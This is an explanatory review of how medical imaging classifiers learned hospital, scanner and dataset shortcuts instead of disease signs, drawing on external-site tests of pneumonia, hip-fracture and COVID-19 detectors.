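# Testing corrections for hospital and scanner shortcuts in medical imaging models at new sites

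## How an imaging model can learn the hospital instead of the disease

Medical image classifiers estimate how likely a patient is to have a given disease from an X-ray, a scan or a tissue slide. Developers train these programs on thousands of example images labeled with a diagnosis. Some of the programs turned out to get part of their accuracy from recognizing which hospital an image came from. Images from different hospitals look slightly different, and the hospitals treat different patients, so a program can use an image's origin as a hint about the diagnosis, regardless of any signs of disease in the image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reported the problem in pneumonia detectors, and *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reported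 it in COVID-19 detectors.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. When a model uses the hospital, scanner or dataset an image came from as a shortcut, it tends to score well on new patients from its training hospitals and worse elsewhere. Researchers have published many remedies, but finding out whether one helps at a new hospital requires testing it there.

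### Training and scoring a classifier

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple arithmetic and output a score between 0 and 1 for each disease. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called parameters. Zech and colleagues used a standard network, DenseNet-121, with 6,963,081 parameters. Developers usually start from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. They feed it labelled medical images in small batches, measure how far the scores are from the labels, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They stop when the error on a separate tuning set no longer falls. This ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM) because it minimises the average error over the pooled training data. The procedure does not distinguish a shadow in the lung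 from a letter in the corner of the film, so both can influence the score if they lower the average error.

Developers hold back a third portion of the data, the test set, until the end. Zech and colleagues put 70% of their patients in training, 10% in tuning and 20% in testing, with no patient in more than one group. The usual measure of success is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.80 means that the sick patient scores higher in about 80 of 100 such pairs. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5.

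One of their models, trained on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, illustrates the remaining terms. *Prevalence* is the share of images in a set that show the disease. Of the 42,396 Mount Sinai radiographs, 14,515 (34.2%) had a pneumonia label. An *internal test* uses new patients from the hospitals or datasets that supplied the training images. On new Mount Sinai patients, the model had an AUC of 0.802. An *external test* uses patients from a hospital or dataset not used in training or model selection. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, the same model had an AUC of 0.717. The *generalization gap* is the internal score minus the external score, here 0.802 − 0.717 = 0.085.

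### The public radiograph collections

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes four public collections of chest radiographs that come up often. NIH ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 frontal radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 radiographs taken at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. CheXpert holds 224,316 radiographs from Stanford Hospital in California, from 2002 to 2017. PadChest holds 160,868 radiographs from Hospital San Juan in Spain, from 2009 to 2017.

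Since each collection comes from a single hospital or health system, training on one and testing on another is an easy external test. Rafferty and Rajan did this with seven network designs and six labels. A DenseNet-161 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average AUC of 0.921 on new ChestX-ray14 patients, 0.723 on PadChest, 0.652 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.516 on CheXpert, which is barely better than guessing. A model's generalization gap therefore depends on the test site. It can even be negative, as it was for a ResNet101 trained on CheXpert, which scored 0.816 on CheXpert itself and 0.880 on PadChest.

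A gap also doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Software extracted most of the labels in these collections from written radiology reports, and it makes mistakes. When two radiologists checked 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both collections. A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital partly because "pneumonia" means something a little different in that hospital's labels.

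### What reveals the site

A *site signature* is anything in an image that reveals which hospital, scanner or dataset it came from. Researchers have identified these:

- Laterality markers. Technicians place a metal token on the patient, or a letter such as "R" on the detector, to show which side is which. The style varies between hospitals, and *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* points out that on some radiographs the letter is missing altogether.
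- Burned-in text and arrows. Some scanners write words into the picture itself, for instance that the machine was portable. Images copied from journal articles often come with arrows.
- Portable scanners. Staff wheel these to patients who are too ill to travel. At Mount Sinai the inpatient wards and the emergency department had machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images in inverted colours, with air in white.
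- Cropping and positioning. DeGrave and colleagues found that the borders of the image and the position of the patient differed between their sources.
- Compression and resizing. Each collection shrinks and compresses its images in its own way before release.
- Contrast and brightness. These depend on exposure settings, detectors and processing software. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, use contrast as their example of a shortcut.
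- Stain colour. Laboratories dye tissue slides with two stains, hematoxylin and eosin, whose recipe and timing vary. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, add the method of preserving the tissue and the calibration of the slide scanner.

Covering the metal markers on radiographs would probably not stop a model from recognizing the hospital, because other parts of the image also identify it. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital instead of the disease, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs. The metal markers strongly influenced its predictions, but when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

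More recent work on the four public collections supports this. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which collection an image came from and got an overall F1 score of 0.993 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to make the same task harder by converting every image to the same format and size, cropping it to the lungs, and putting black patches over the top corners, where markers usually sit. Their best network still identified the right collection 99.28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was 98.96% with everything but the heart and lungs blanked out, and about 94% with the cropped images shrunk to 32 pixels across.

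Dack and Dai then scrambled the pixels of each cropped image, which destroys all anatomy and leaves only the mix of light and dark. The score fell to about 63%, still far above chance. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in pixel intensity and texture. This makes it hard to erase, because the same pixels also show the disease.

Networks can also identify the hospital from tissue slides. Howard and colleagues trained networks to recognise which institution had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American archive of tumour slides. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so most of the information came from the images rather than from who the patients were. *Biased data, biased AI* covered more than 140 institutions in the same archive. Features from a network not trained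 on medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network of the same structure trained to tell cancers apart did so with more than 86% accuracy.

Pathology has since moved to foundation models, large networks that developers train on huge collections of mostly unlabelled slides and then adapt to particular tasks, but the problem persists. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) states that these models' internal representations still predict the medical centre with high accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 such models across 34 medical centres, whose results indicate persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences.

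### When the site becomes a shortcut

The site can become a shortcut only if a model can identify it from the image and the disease is more common at some sites than at others.

Suppose hospitals A and B each have 100 patients, with 50 sick at A and 10 sick at B. A program that ignores the lungs and gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one reaches an AUC of 0.74 on the pooled patients, counting ties as half. On hospital A's patients alone, its AUC is 0.5 because they all get the same score. At a third hospital, its scores have no connection with disease, so it does no better than chance. If 30 patients were sick at A and 30 at B, its AUC on the pooled patients would also be 0.5.

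Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the general form. They write about groups of patients, such as men and women, but the formula holds equally for sites:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

Here x is the image, y the diagnosis and a the site. The term p(a | x), the probability that the image came from site a, shows how well the image identifies the site. If the image identifies the site with certainty, this term is 1 for the true site and 0 for the others, and the network can apply a separate rule, p(y | x, a), to each site. If the image contains no information about the site, p(a | x) equals each site's share of the data, and the network averages the sites' rules with the same weights for every image.

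Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with this shadow has about a 61% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the prevalence is 34.2%, but about 3.5% at the NIH, where the prevalence is 1.2%. A network that gives each answer at the right hospital is more accurate at those two hospitals than one that gives a single compromise. Ordinary training readily finds this shortcut because it lowers the error at the training hospitals. But a patient at a third hospital gets the answer suited to whichever training hospital the image resembles.

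Disease affects the image, and a diagnostic model should use that connection. The site also affects the image through its scanners, settings and markers, and it affects the mix of patients because hospitals differ in their specialties, their neighbourhoods and the severity of the cases they receive. Site is therefore a common cause, or *confounder*, of the image's appearance and the diagnosis. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) illustrates confounding with sunlight, which damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, although taking vitamin D doesn't cause it. Similarly, a scanner's contrast can predict pneumonia because both vary by hospital.

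Castro and colleagues also distinguish five kinds of change that can occur when a model is applied to new data. Two of these are *acquisition shift*, a change in how the equipment produces images, and *prevalence shift*, a change in how common the disease is. They imagine a prostate cancer model developed on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men. In ordinary clinics with older patients and weaker scanners, the model might use image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

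A site can be a single ward or department within a hospital. Ong Ly and colleagues point out that wards in the same hospital see different proportions of each illness and use different equipment. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was present in 41.1% of portable radiographs from the inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network correctly identified which of the two each of 6,254 test images came from.

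Confounding by site is complete when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave and colleagues found this in the training data of several COVID-19 detectors. The problem persists in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), which uses a public collection of brain MRI scans in which almost all the tumour-free images come from one source. A network that recognised only the source could get a nearly perfect score on such data.

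*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between a cue being present in a model's representation and the model relying on it. A network may encode the hospital without using it in the diagnosis, so evidence that the site can be identified is not enough to show reliance. To show that, researchers have to change the suspected cue while keeping the disease constant, and see whether the score changes.

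### What counts as a correction

A *correction* is any change to the images, training data, training method or outputs meant to stop a model from using a shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026) survey these corrections in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. Developers can mask the corner of a radiograph where the marker sits, or resample the training set until disease is equally common at every site. During training, they can penalise the network whenever its internal representation reveals the site. After training, they can prune the parts of the network that produce biased predictions.

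Jones and Glocker prove that removing this kind of information from a model's representation must do some harm when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. If the site truly helped to predict the diagnosis in training, it helps on such a test too, and the corrected model has lost useful information. The correction can only help where the link between site and disease has changed. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that site differences may go with real differences in severity, referral or lesion visibility, so a method that removes all trace of the site may also remove useful medical information.

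A correction is useful if it improves the model's performance at a hospital the model has never seen. Measuring this requires comparing the model with and without the correction on the same external patients. Two easier results can be mistaken for this improvement. A correction can make the site harder to identify from the model without improving diagnosis. It can also shrink the generalization gap without improving external performance. For example, if a correction lowers the internal AUC from 0.80 to 0.74 and leaves the external AUC at 0.72, the gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, but the model ranks patients at the new hospital no better than before.

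## What testing at other hospitals showed about pneumonia detectors

In 2018, Zech and colleagues knew of no study that had checked whether neural networks for reading radiographs worked on data from outside hospitals, although early pneumonia detectors for chest radiographs looked promising. They rebuilt one of these detectors, CheXNet, whose developers had reported its accuracy on NIH images, and tested it across three American hospital systems.

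### Three hospital systems and five comparisons

Besides the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs, the study used 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care, which brought the total to 158,323. Pneumonia prevalence in Indiana was 1.0%, close to the 1.2% at the NIH and far below the 34.2% at Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai patients were also older, with an average age of 63, compared with 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, and all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

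Zech and colleagues trained the same DenseNet-121 design on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing. Each network learned to predict nine diagnoses at once, which was meant to improve training, but they compared the networks only on pneumonia. The table gives the AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Training hospital | Internal test | External test at NIH | External test at Mount Sinai | External test in Indiana |
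|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | – | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | – | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | – | – | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

All five external AUCs were lower than the corresponding internal ones, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks did significantly worse at each other's hospitals, as did the jointly trained network in Indiana. The AUCs of the two single-hospital networks were 0.025 and 0.046 lower in Indiana, which could be chance.

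That doesn't mean they worked equally well there. Only 39 Indiana images had a pneumonia label, so the confidence intervals are about 0.16 wide. The NIH network's loss of 0.055 at Mount Sinai was clearly significant because that test set had 8,388 images, about a third of them positive. The Mount Sinai network's loss in Indiana was nearly as large, but the test set was too small to confirm it.

The jointly trained network's internal AUC of 0.931, measured on pooled images from both hospitals, was high largely because the network could also distinguish Mount Sinai images from NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues scored the network on each hospital's patients separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. These scores were about the same as those of the networks trained at one hospital, so joint training had hardly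 improved the detection of pneumonia within either hospital.

In Indiana the jointly trained network still had the highest AUC of the three, although the intervals overlap. So there is no sign that pooling data from the two hospitals made the detector worse at a new one, and it may have helped. But anyone who saw only the internal score would have expected the network to perform much better in Indiana than it did.

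The loss looks larger when the detector has to make yes-or-no decisions. Zech and colleagues imagined a screening tool and set the threshold in each test set to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. The joint network then correctly cleared 70.6% of the images without pneumonia in the internal test and 23.0% in Indiana. For the Mount Sinai network, the share fell from 43.2% to 9.0%. The Indiana percentages are fragile because catching at least 95% of the 39 cases there means catching 38, so the threshold depended on the one case with the second-lowest score.

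### Signs of the hospital all over the image

The network identified the hospital almost without error for NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs. It was slightly less accurate for Indiana, where it correctly classified 737 of 771 test images (95.6%).

Zech and colleagues looked for clues to the hospital in the network's last image layer, which divides each radiograph into a 7 × 7 grid. For each of the 49 regions, they calculated how strongly it indicated the NIH. In the 100 NIH radiographs they examined, an average of about 36 regions each indicated the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no radiograph had fewer than 21 such regions. The corners contributed most. This is good evidence that clues to the hospital are spread widely across the image. But in a network this deep, each region also takes in information from outside its own square, so the result doesn't prove that 36 separate pieces of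 the film would each be enough on its own to identify the hospital.

Dack and Dai later used a more direct method, removing parts of the images and training again. Besides the lung-only images described earlier, they tried drawings that kept only thin white outlines of the organs, with none of the original brightness or texture. Their best network still identified which of four public collections a drawing came from about 88.6% of the time. One possible clue is framing, since each lung filled on average about 16–17% of the picture in PadChest and 12–14% in the other three collections.

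### Several sites inside one hospital

The network that sorted Mount Sinai's portable radiographs into wards and emergency department without a mistake could have used several differences between the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The emergency images also had inverted colours and distinctive text about the side of the body and the portable scanner. The researchers noticed these differences only when they later looked through the images by hand.

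A detector trained at a single hospital can still learn a shortcut, even if it is meant to be used only there. Pneumonia was more common on the wards at Mount Sinai, so a network could gain accuracy by giving every ward image a slightly higher score. Zech and colleagues showed that this shortcut was available, but they did not test whether their pneumonia detectors used it. Testing on new Mount Sinai patients would not expose it, because those patients pass through the same departments and machines.

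### Labels and patients also differed

Differences in labelling can also lower accuracy at a new hospital, and here each hospital's labels were made differently. In Indiana, curators read the radiology reports and labelled the images by hand. For the NIH images, software applied handwritten rules to the reports. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports themselves and trained a program on them to label the rest. Their method counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

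Mount Sinai's 34.2% prevalence therefore reflects both sicker patients and a looser definition. The five comparisons can't separate the effect of these differences from that of a shortcut. Another experiment in the same study provides stronger evidence, because the researchers changed how common pneumonia was in each hospital's training data.

### A hip-fracture detector tested on matched patients

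Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts without testing at another hospital. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai health system, about 3% of which were labeled as fractures. They also had data on five patient traits (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor marked the order as a priority.

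All 20 variables, including fracture, were predictable from the image to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model (in a two-way version of the task), 0.79 for the priority mark and 0.78 for fracture. A model that used only data on how the hospital handled the case predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

The researchers then changed the test set. They kept its 207 fracture images and chose a comparison image without a fracture for each one, making the pairs more and more alike:

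- With randomly chosen comparison images, the AUC was 0.77.
- With patients of similar age and sex, it was 0.76.
- With patients similar in all five traits, it was 0.67.
- With patients also similar in how the hospital had handled them, it was 0.52, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.58.

The detector did no better than guessing in the last comparison, where scanner, department and patient traits no longer separated the two groups. It had relied almost entirely on those differences. This comparison is more informative than a drop in performance at a second hospital, because the scanners and the labelling method stay the same and only the link between the recorded variables and the fracture changes. But it requires detailed records, and Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public radiology collections lack them.

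However, the detector's simple design made a shortcut likely. The researchers took a network trained on everyday photographs, left its inner layers unchanged, and summarised each radiograph for the classifier in ten numbers chosen to capture the largest differences between images. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, and the classifier had only 572 training images with a fracture.

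Badgeley and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the results of a better hip-fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison images. That model had about twice as many training images, and 12% of its images showed a fracture. It also zoomed in on the hip joint before making a diagnosis and kept far more image detail. Any of these could explain the difference. The Adelaide records also had fewer variables to match on, so the test could have missed a shortcut that relied on an unrecorded variable. Still, the result suggests that a network can learn the disease itself from ordinary hospital data.

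### Current models for chest radiographs

Developers now often start from a foundation model and leave it unchanged. The model turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the developers train only a small classifier on those numbers. If the embedding contains information about which hospital the image came from, every classifier built on it has access to that information.

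In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested 18 public models on radiographs from a collection covering 79 American sites. None of the models' documentation lists this collection as training data. Some of the models were trained on chest radiographs and others on photographs or tissue slides. A simple classifier using the models' embeddings identified the scanner manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of images. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right for 31.9%. The classifier identified the institution, out of 37, for 46.6% of images, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common institution.

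The institution score is well below the 99% that networks reach on the four big public collections. The owners of those collections processed their images differently for release, which probably makes the collections easier to tell apart than hospitals within one collection. The classifier was also much simpler than a network trained end to end to recognise the site. Recognising one hospital among many may therefore be harder than it appeared in the older experiments, but the embeddings clearly encode the scanner manufacturer.

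The same study trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, using each image's similarity to 1,024 reference radiographs instead of its raw embedding, and tested them on other collections. Averaged over the 18 models, the AUC was 0.077 lower on CheXpert than on MIMIC-CXR, 0.040 lower on NIH ChestX-ray14 and 0.151 lower on a Vietnamese collection of children's radiographs. It did not change significantly on PadChest or on a collection of Vietnamese adults' radiographs. The drop on the children's radiographs is probably due as much to the patients' age as to the change of hospital. The original training data for a few of the models included images from CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, so these collections were not strictly external tests for those models.

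Losses can be smaller still when developers retrain the whole network. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) started with general image models that had seen no medical images and trained them fully on 153,255 MIMIC-CXR radiographs. With images 512 pixels across, the AUC fell by 0.009 to 0.027 on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. These are averages over seven labels, including pneumonia, so the loss for pneumonia alone could be larger.

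The two 2026 studies show that the scanner and hospital can be identified from the embeddings, and that accuracy falls at some new hospitals. Neither study matched patients as Badgeley and colleagues did, so they don't show that the scanner and hospital information in the embeddings causes the drop in accuracy.

The small losses are hard to reconcile with the results of Rafferty and Rajan, who also trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert. Their seven networks had internal AUCs from 0.760 to 0.893 but scored between 0.498 and 0.582 on CheXpert, which is close to guessing. Different labelling rules probably don't explain the gap, since the same software labelled both collections. A site shortcut alone would have to be extraordinarily strong to produce such scores, because the labels also included an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, which are not subtle findings.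 The training set was much smaller than the 2026 study's, and the two teams prepared their images differently. Chance in training may also matter, because Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once per collection. Two of their MIMIC-CXR networks had internal AUCs of 0.872 and 0.875, yet on PadChest one scored 0.860 and the other 0.485.

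## What testing at other sources showed about COVID-19 detectors

The pneumonia detectors of 2018 were trained on images of both sick and healthy patients from every training hospital. Few COVID-19 radiographs were available in early 2020, so researchers trained many of the first COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, which completely confounded diagnosis with site.

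### How researchers put together the first training sets

Most of the early positive images came from a public repository that Cohen and colleagues set up. It collected figures from scientific papers, pictures from websites and images that doctors uploaded. It held only 144 frontal radiographs when Maguolo and Nanni used it for *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020). The negative images came from older collections such as NIH ChestX-ray14, which predates the disease.

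Maguolo and Nanni describe one team that combined 50 positive images from the repository with 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's radiographs and reported 98% accuracy. COVID-Net, a network trained on a merged dataset called COVIDx, reached 92% accuracy on a test set with only 31 COVID-19 images. By contrast, an Italian team that collected its own positive and healthy images got an AUC of 0.80.

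The children's collection was a particularly bad choice of comparison group for adult COVID-19 patients, because a network can do very well by telling children from adults. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers on COVID-19 imaging models and found that 16 used the collection's pneumonia cases for comparison, commonly without mentioning that the patients were between one and five years old.

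The formula for p(y | x) given earlier becomes very simple when confounding is complete. If source A has only sick patients and source B only healthy ones, then p(sick | x, A) = 1 and p(sick | x, B) = 0, which leaves

p(sick | x) = 1 · p(A | x) + 0 · p(B | x) = p(A | x)

In such data, a patient is sick exactly when the image came from source A. A network that recognises the source perfectly makes no errors, so researchers cannot use the training data or an internal test to distinguish it from a network that recognises the disease. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this also rules out a common family of corrections, which train the network to ignore the source of an image. When source and diagnosis coincide completely, a network that ignores the source must ignore the diagnosis too.

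### Tests with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested how much a network could learn when most of the lungs were hidden. They used the COVID-19 repository and three collections without COVID-19: the NIH images, CheXpert and the children's radiographs. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square up to 300 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet, an older and fairly simple convolutional network, to identify the source of each image.

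The AUC for telling any two sources apart was between 0.92 and 0.999. The repository was the hardest to recognise, probably because its images came from doctors all over the world. A detector trained and tested on these sources could therefore reach an AUC above 0.9 with almost no information about the lungs.

In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from all others, again with the lungs hidden. They left one of the three negative collections out of training and used it for the test. The AUC was 0.68 when they left out the NIH images, 0.62 for CheXpert, and 0.36 for the children's radiographs. An AUC of 0.36 means the network usually rated the children's images as more likely to be COVID-19 than real COVID-19 images. Apparently, it had learned to recognize the two negative collections in its training data and classified anything unfamiliar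 as COVID-19.

This test was only half external, because the negative images were new but the positive ones still came from the same repository. Even so, the network scored 0.68, better than chance, with almost none of the lungs visible in its input. A modest score on outside data is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned the disease.

### Two composite datasets

DeGrave and colleagues gave their networks the whole image. They built two datasets, trained networks on each, and tested them on the other, so both the positive and the negative test images came from different sources than the training images.

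| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 images from 262 patients, from publications and websites | 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at the NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596 images from 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 images from 63,939 patients at one hospital in the same region (PadChest) |

The researchers built Dataset I to resemble the training data of the published detectors. They meant Dataset II to be better, because both halves came from the same region and were published by the same research team. They kept only upright frontal radiographs and trained a DenseNet-121, which several of the published detectors also used.

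The networks had AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives 0.5, they lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. The internal score for Dataset I was also based on very few sick patients, because the researchers set aside only a tenth of the 408 positive images for testing.

The networks trained on the Spanish data (Dataset II) also failed, which DeGrave and colleagues had not expected. Confounding was still complete in this dataset, because all the negative images came from one hospital and all the positive images came from a group of hospitals. The two collections also covered different years, and equipment and image processing may have changed over that time. Choosing sources from one region made the collections more alike, but a network could still tell them apart.

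The journal version of the study appeared in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models, because the published instructions for building a detector can produce many slightly different networks. Network design had little effect on performance, but co-author Janizek said that changing the data and collecting better data had a sizable effect.

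### Other explanations for the gap

A network might do badly on the other dataset for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested three of them.

Large networks may be especially prone to learning accidental patterns, so the researchers also trained AlexNet and a much simpler model, a logistic regression on 1,024 image features from a network trained on everyday photographs. The gap between performance on the training source and on other sources was no smaller. Training networks to predict only COVID-19, instead of 15 conditions at once, didn't reduce it either.

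The third possibility was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Images in scientific papers usually show signs of the disease. The Spanish patients counted as positive because of a laboratory test, and some of them may have had normal-looking lungs, which no detector could identify as COVID-19. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

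These checks make a shortcut the most likely explanation, but they don't prove it. Even a network that had learned real signs of disease could do badly on images from another source because their compression or contrast was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore looked for specific cues and altered them.

### Finding and changing the cues

To find possible shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted laterality markers, arrows in images from publications, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

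The researchers then trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second cannot distinguish from real ones. One image-producing network made negative radiographs look positive, and another did the reverse. Each altered image also had to be convertible back to the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The networks made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

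The detectors reliably gave these altered images the opposite diagnosis, so the alterations included most of what the detectors relied on. Since the lungs, markers and borders all changed together, this experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

To test a single cue, the researchers swapped the text markers between one positive and one negative image and measured the change in the predicted odds of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The negative image's marker lowered the positive image's odds by a factor of about 280, more than any random patch did. The negative image's odds rose about a million-fold after the marker swap, and only four random patches raised them more.

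Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the detector's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

These large factors may have little effect in practice. If a network initially gives a patient a near-zero probability of COVID-19, the odds can rise a million-fold without changing the diagnosis. The example shows that the network used the marker, since nothing in the lungs had changed. But it comes from one pair of images and doesn't show how much of the overall accuracy depended on markers. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts can also work at new hospitals, so even the external scores may overstate how well the networks detected the disease.

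### Sharpness and contrast

Markers and arrows are easy to see once someone looks for them. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) looked for differences in sharpness and contrast, which affect the whole image, including the lungs. They wanted a way to find these differences in a dataset before anyone trained a detector on it.

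The researchers randomly divided 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR into two equal groups. They altered the sharpness of the images in one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Since none of the patients had a recorded disease and the division was random, the network could only learn to tell them apart by sharpness. They trained another network on contrast in the same way and called the two networks "shortcut detectives".

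Each detective had to pass two checks before use. The first was needed because COVID-19 itself changes the brightness of the lungs, so a detective might detect the disease instead of the equipment. The researchers ran the detectives on radiographs from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and months. The AUCs for separating positive from negative images were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. For the second check, the researchers deliberately altered the sharpness or contrast of one group, and the detectives separated the groups perfectly.

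Although neither network had been trained to recognise COVID-19, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative images on COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective did so with an AUC of 0.81. On three collections that medical professionals assembled, the AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. Some of these differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, but the Henry Ford data gave similar values, so any remaining differences were probably small.

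Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 detector on roughly 30,000 COVIDx images and another on roughly 25,000 Henry Ford images. They tested both on the three medically curated collections: one from the University of Wisconsin, one from 11 hospitals in the Valencia region, and one from MIDRC, which pools images from many institutions. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC |
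|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The detector with the perfect internal score scored 0.17 to 0.18 lower than the other at every new site, so choosing between them on internal results would have meant picking the wrong one. Its failure can't be attributed to sharpness and contrast alone, because COVIDx differs from the Henry Ford data in other ways. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that almost all the children in an earlier version of COVIDx were in the group with other kinds of pneumonia. Models trained on that version correctly classified no more than 45% of images from outside sources. Isolating the effect of sharpness and contrast would require equalising them in COVIDx and training again, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work.

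The Valencia results also help explain why DeGrave's Spanish dataset failed. Zhang and colleagues took both positive and negative patients from the same hospitals during the first months of the pandemic, and the detectors barely distinguished the two groups. DeGrave and colleagues had used positive images from the same regional hospital system but took the negatives from PadChest. Both groups seem to need to come from the same hospitals over the same period, not just from the same region.

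### What became of the detectors

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers on COVID-19 imaging models that appeared between January 1 and October 3, 2020. They found 2,212, of which 319 were still relevant after screening. Of these, 258 didn't describe their methods well enough to pass a quality check. The reviewers judged that none of the models in the remaining 61 papers had potential clinical use.

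Shortcuts were only one of the reasons. Many studies had too few COVID-19 patients, and 47 of the 61 had used only internal tests. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one of these the "external" dataset contained the images used for training. The overlap went unnoticed in that study because public datasets are often combined and released again under new names. Roberts and colleagues call these combined datasets "Frankenstein datasets".

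The faulty detectors probably did little direct harm. In an article by his computer science school, the Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

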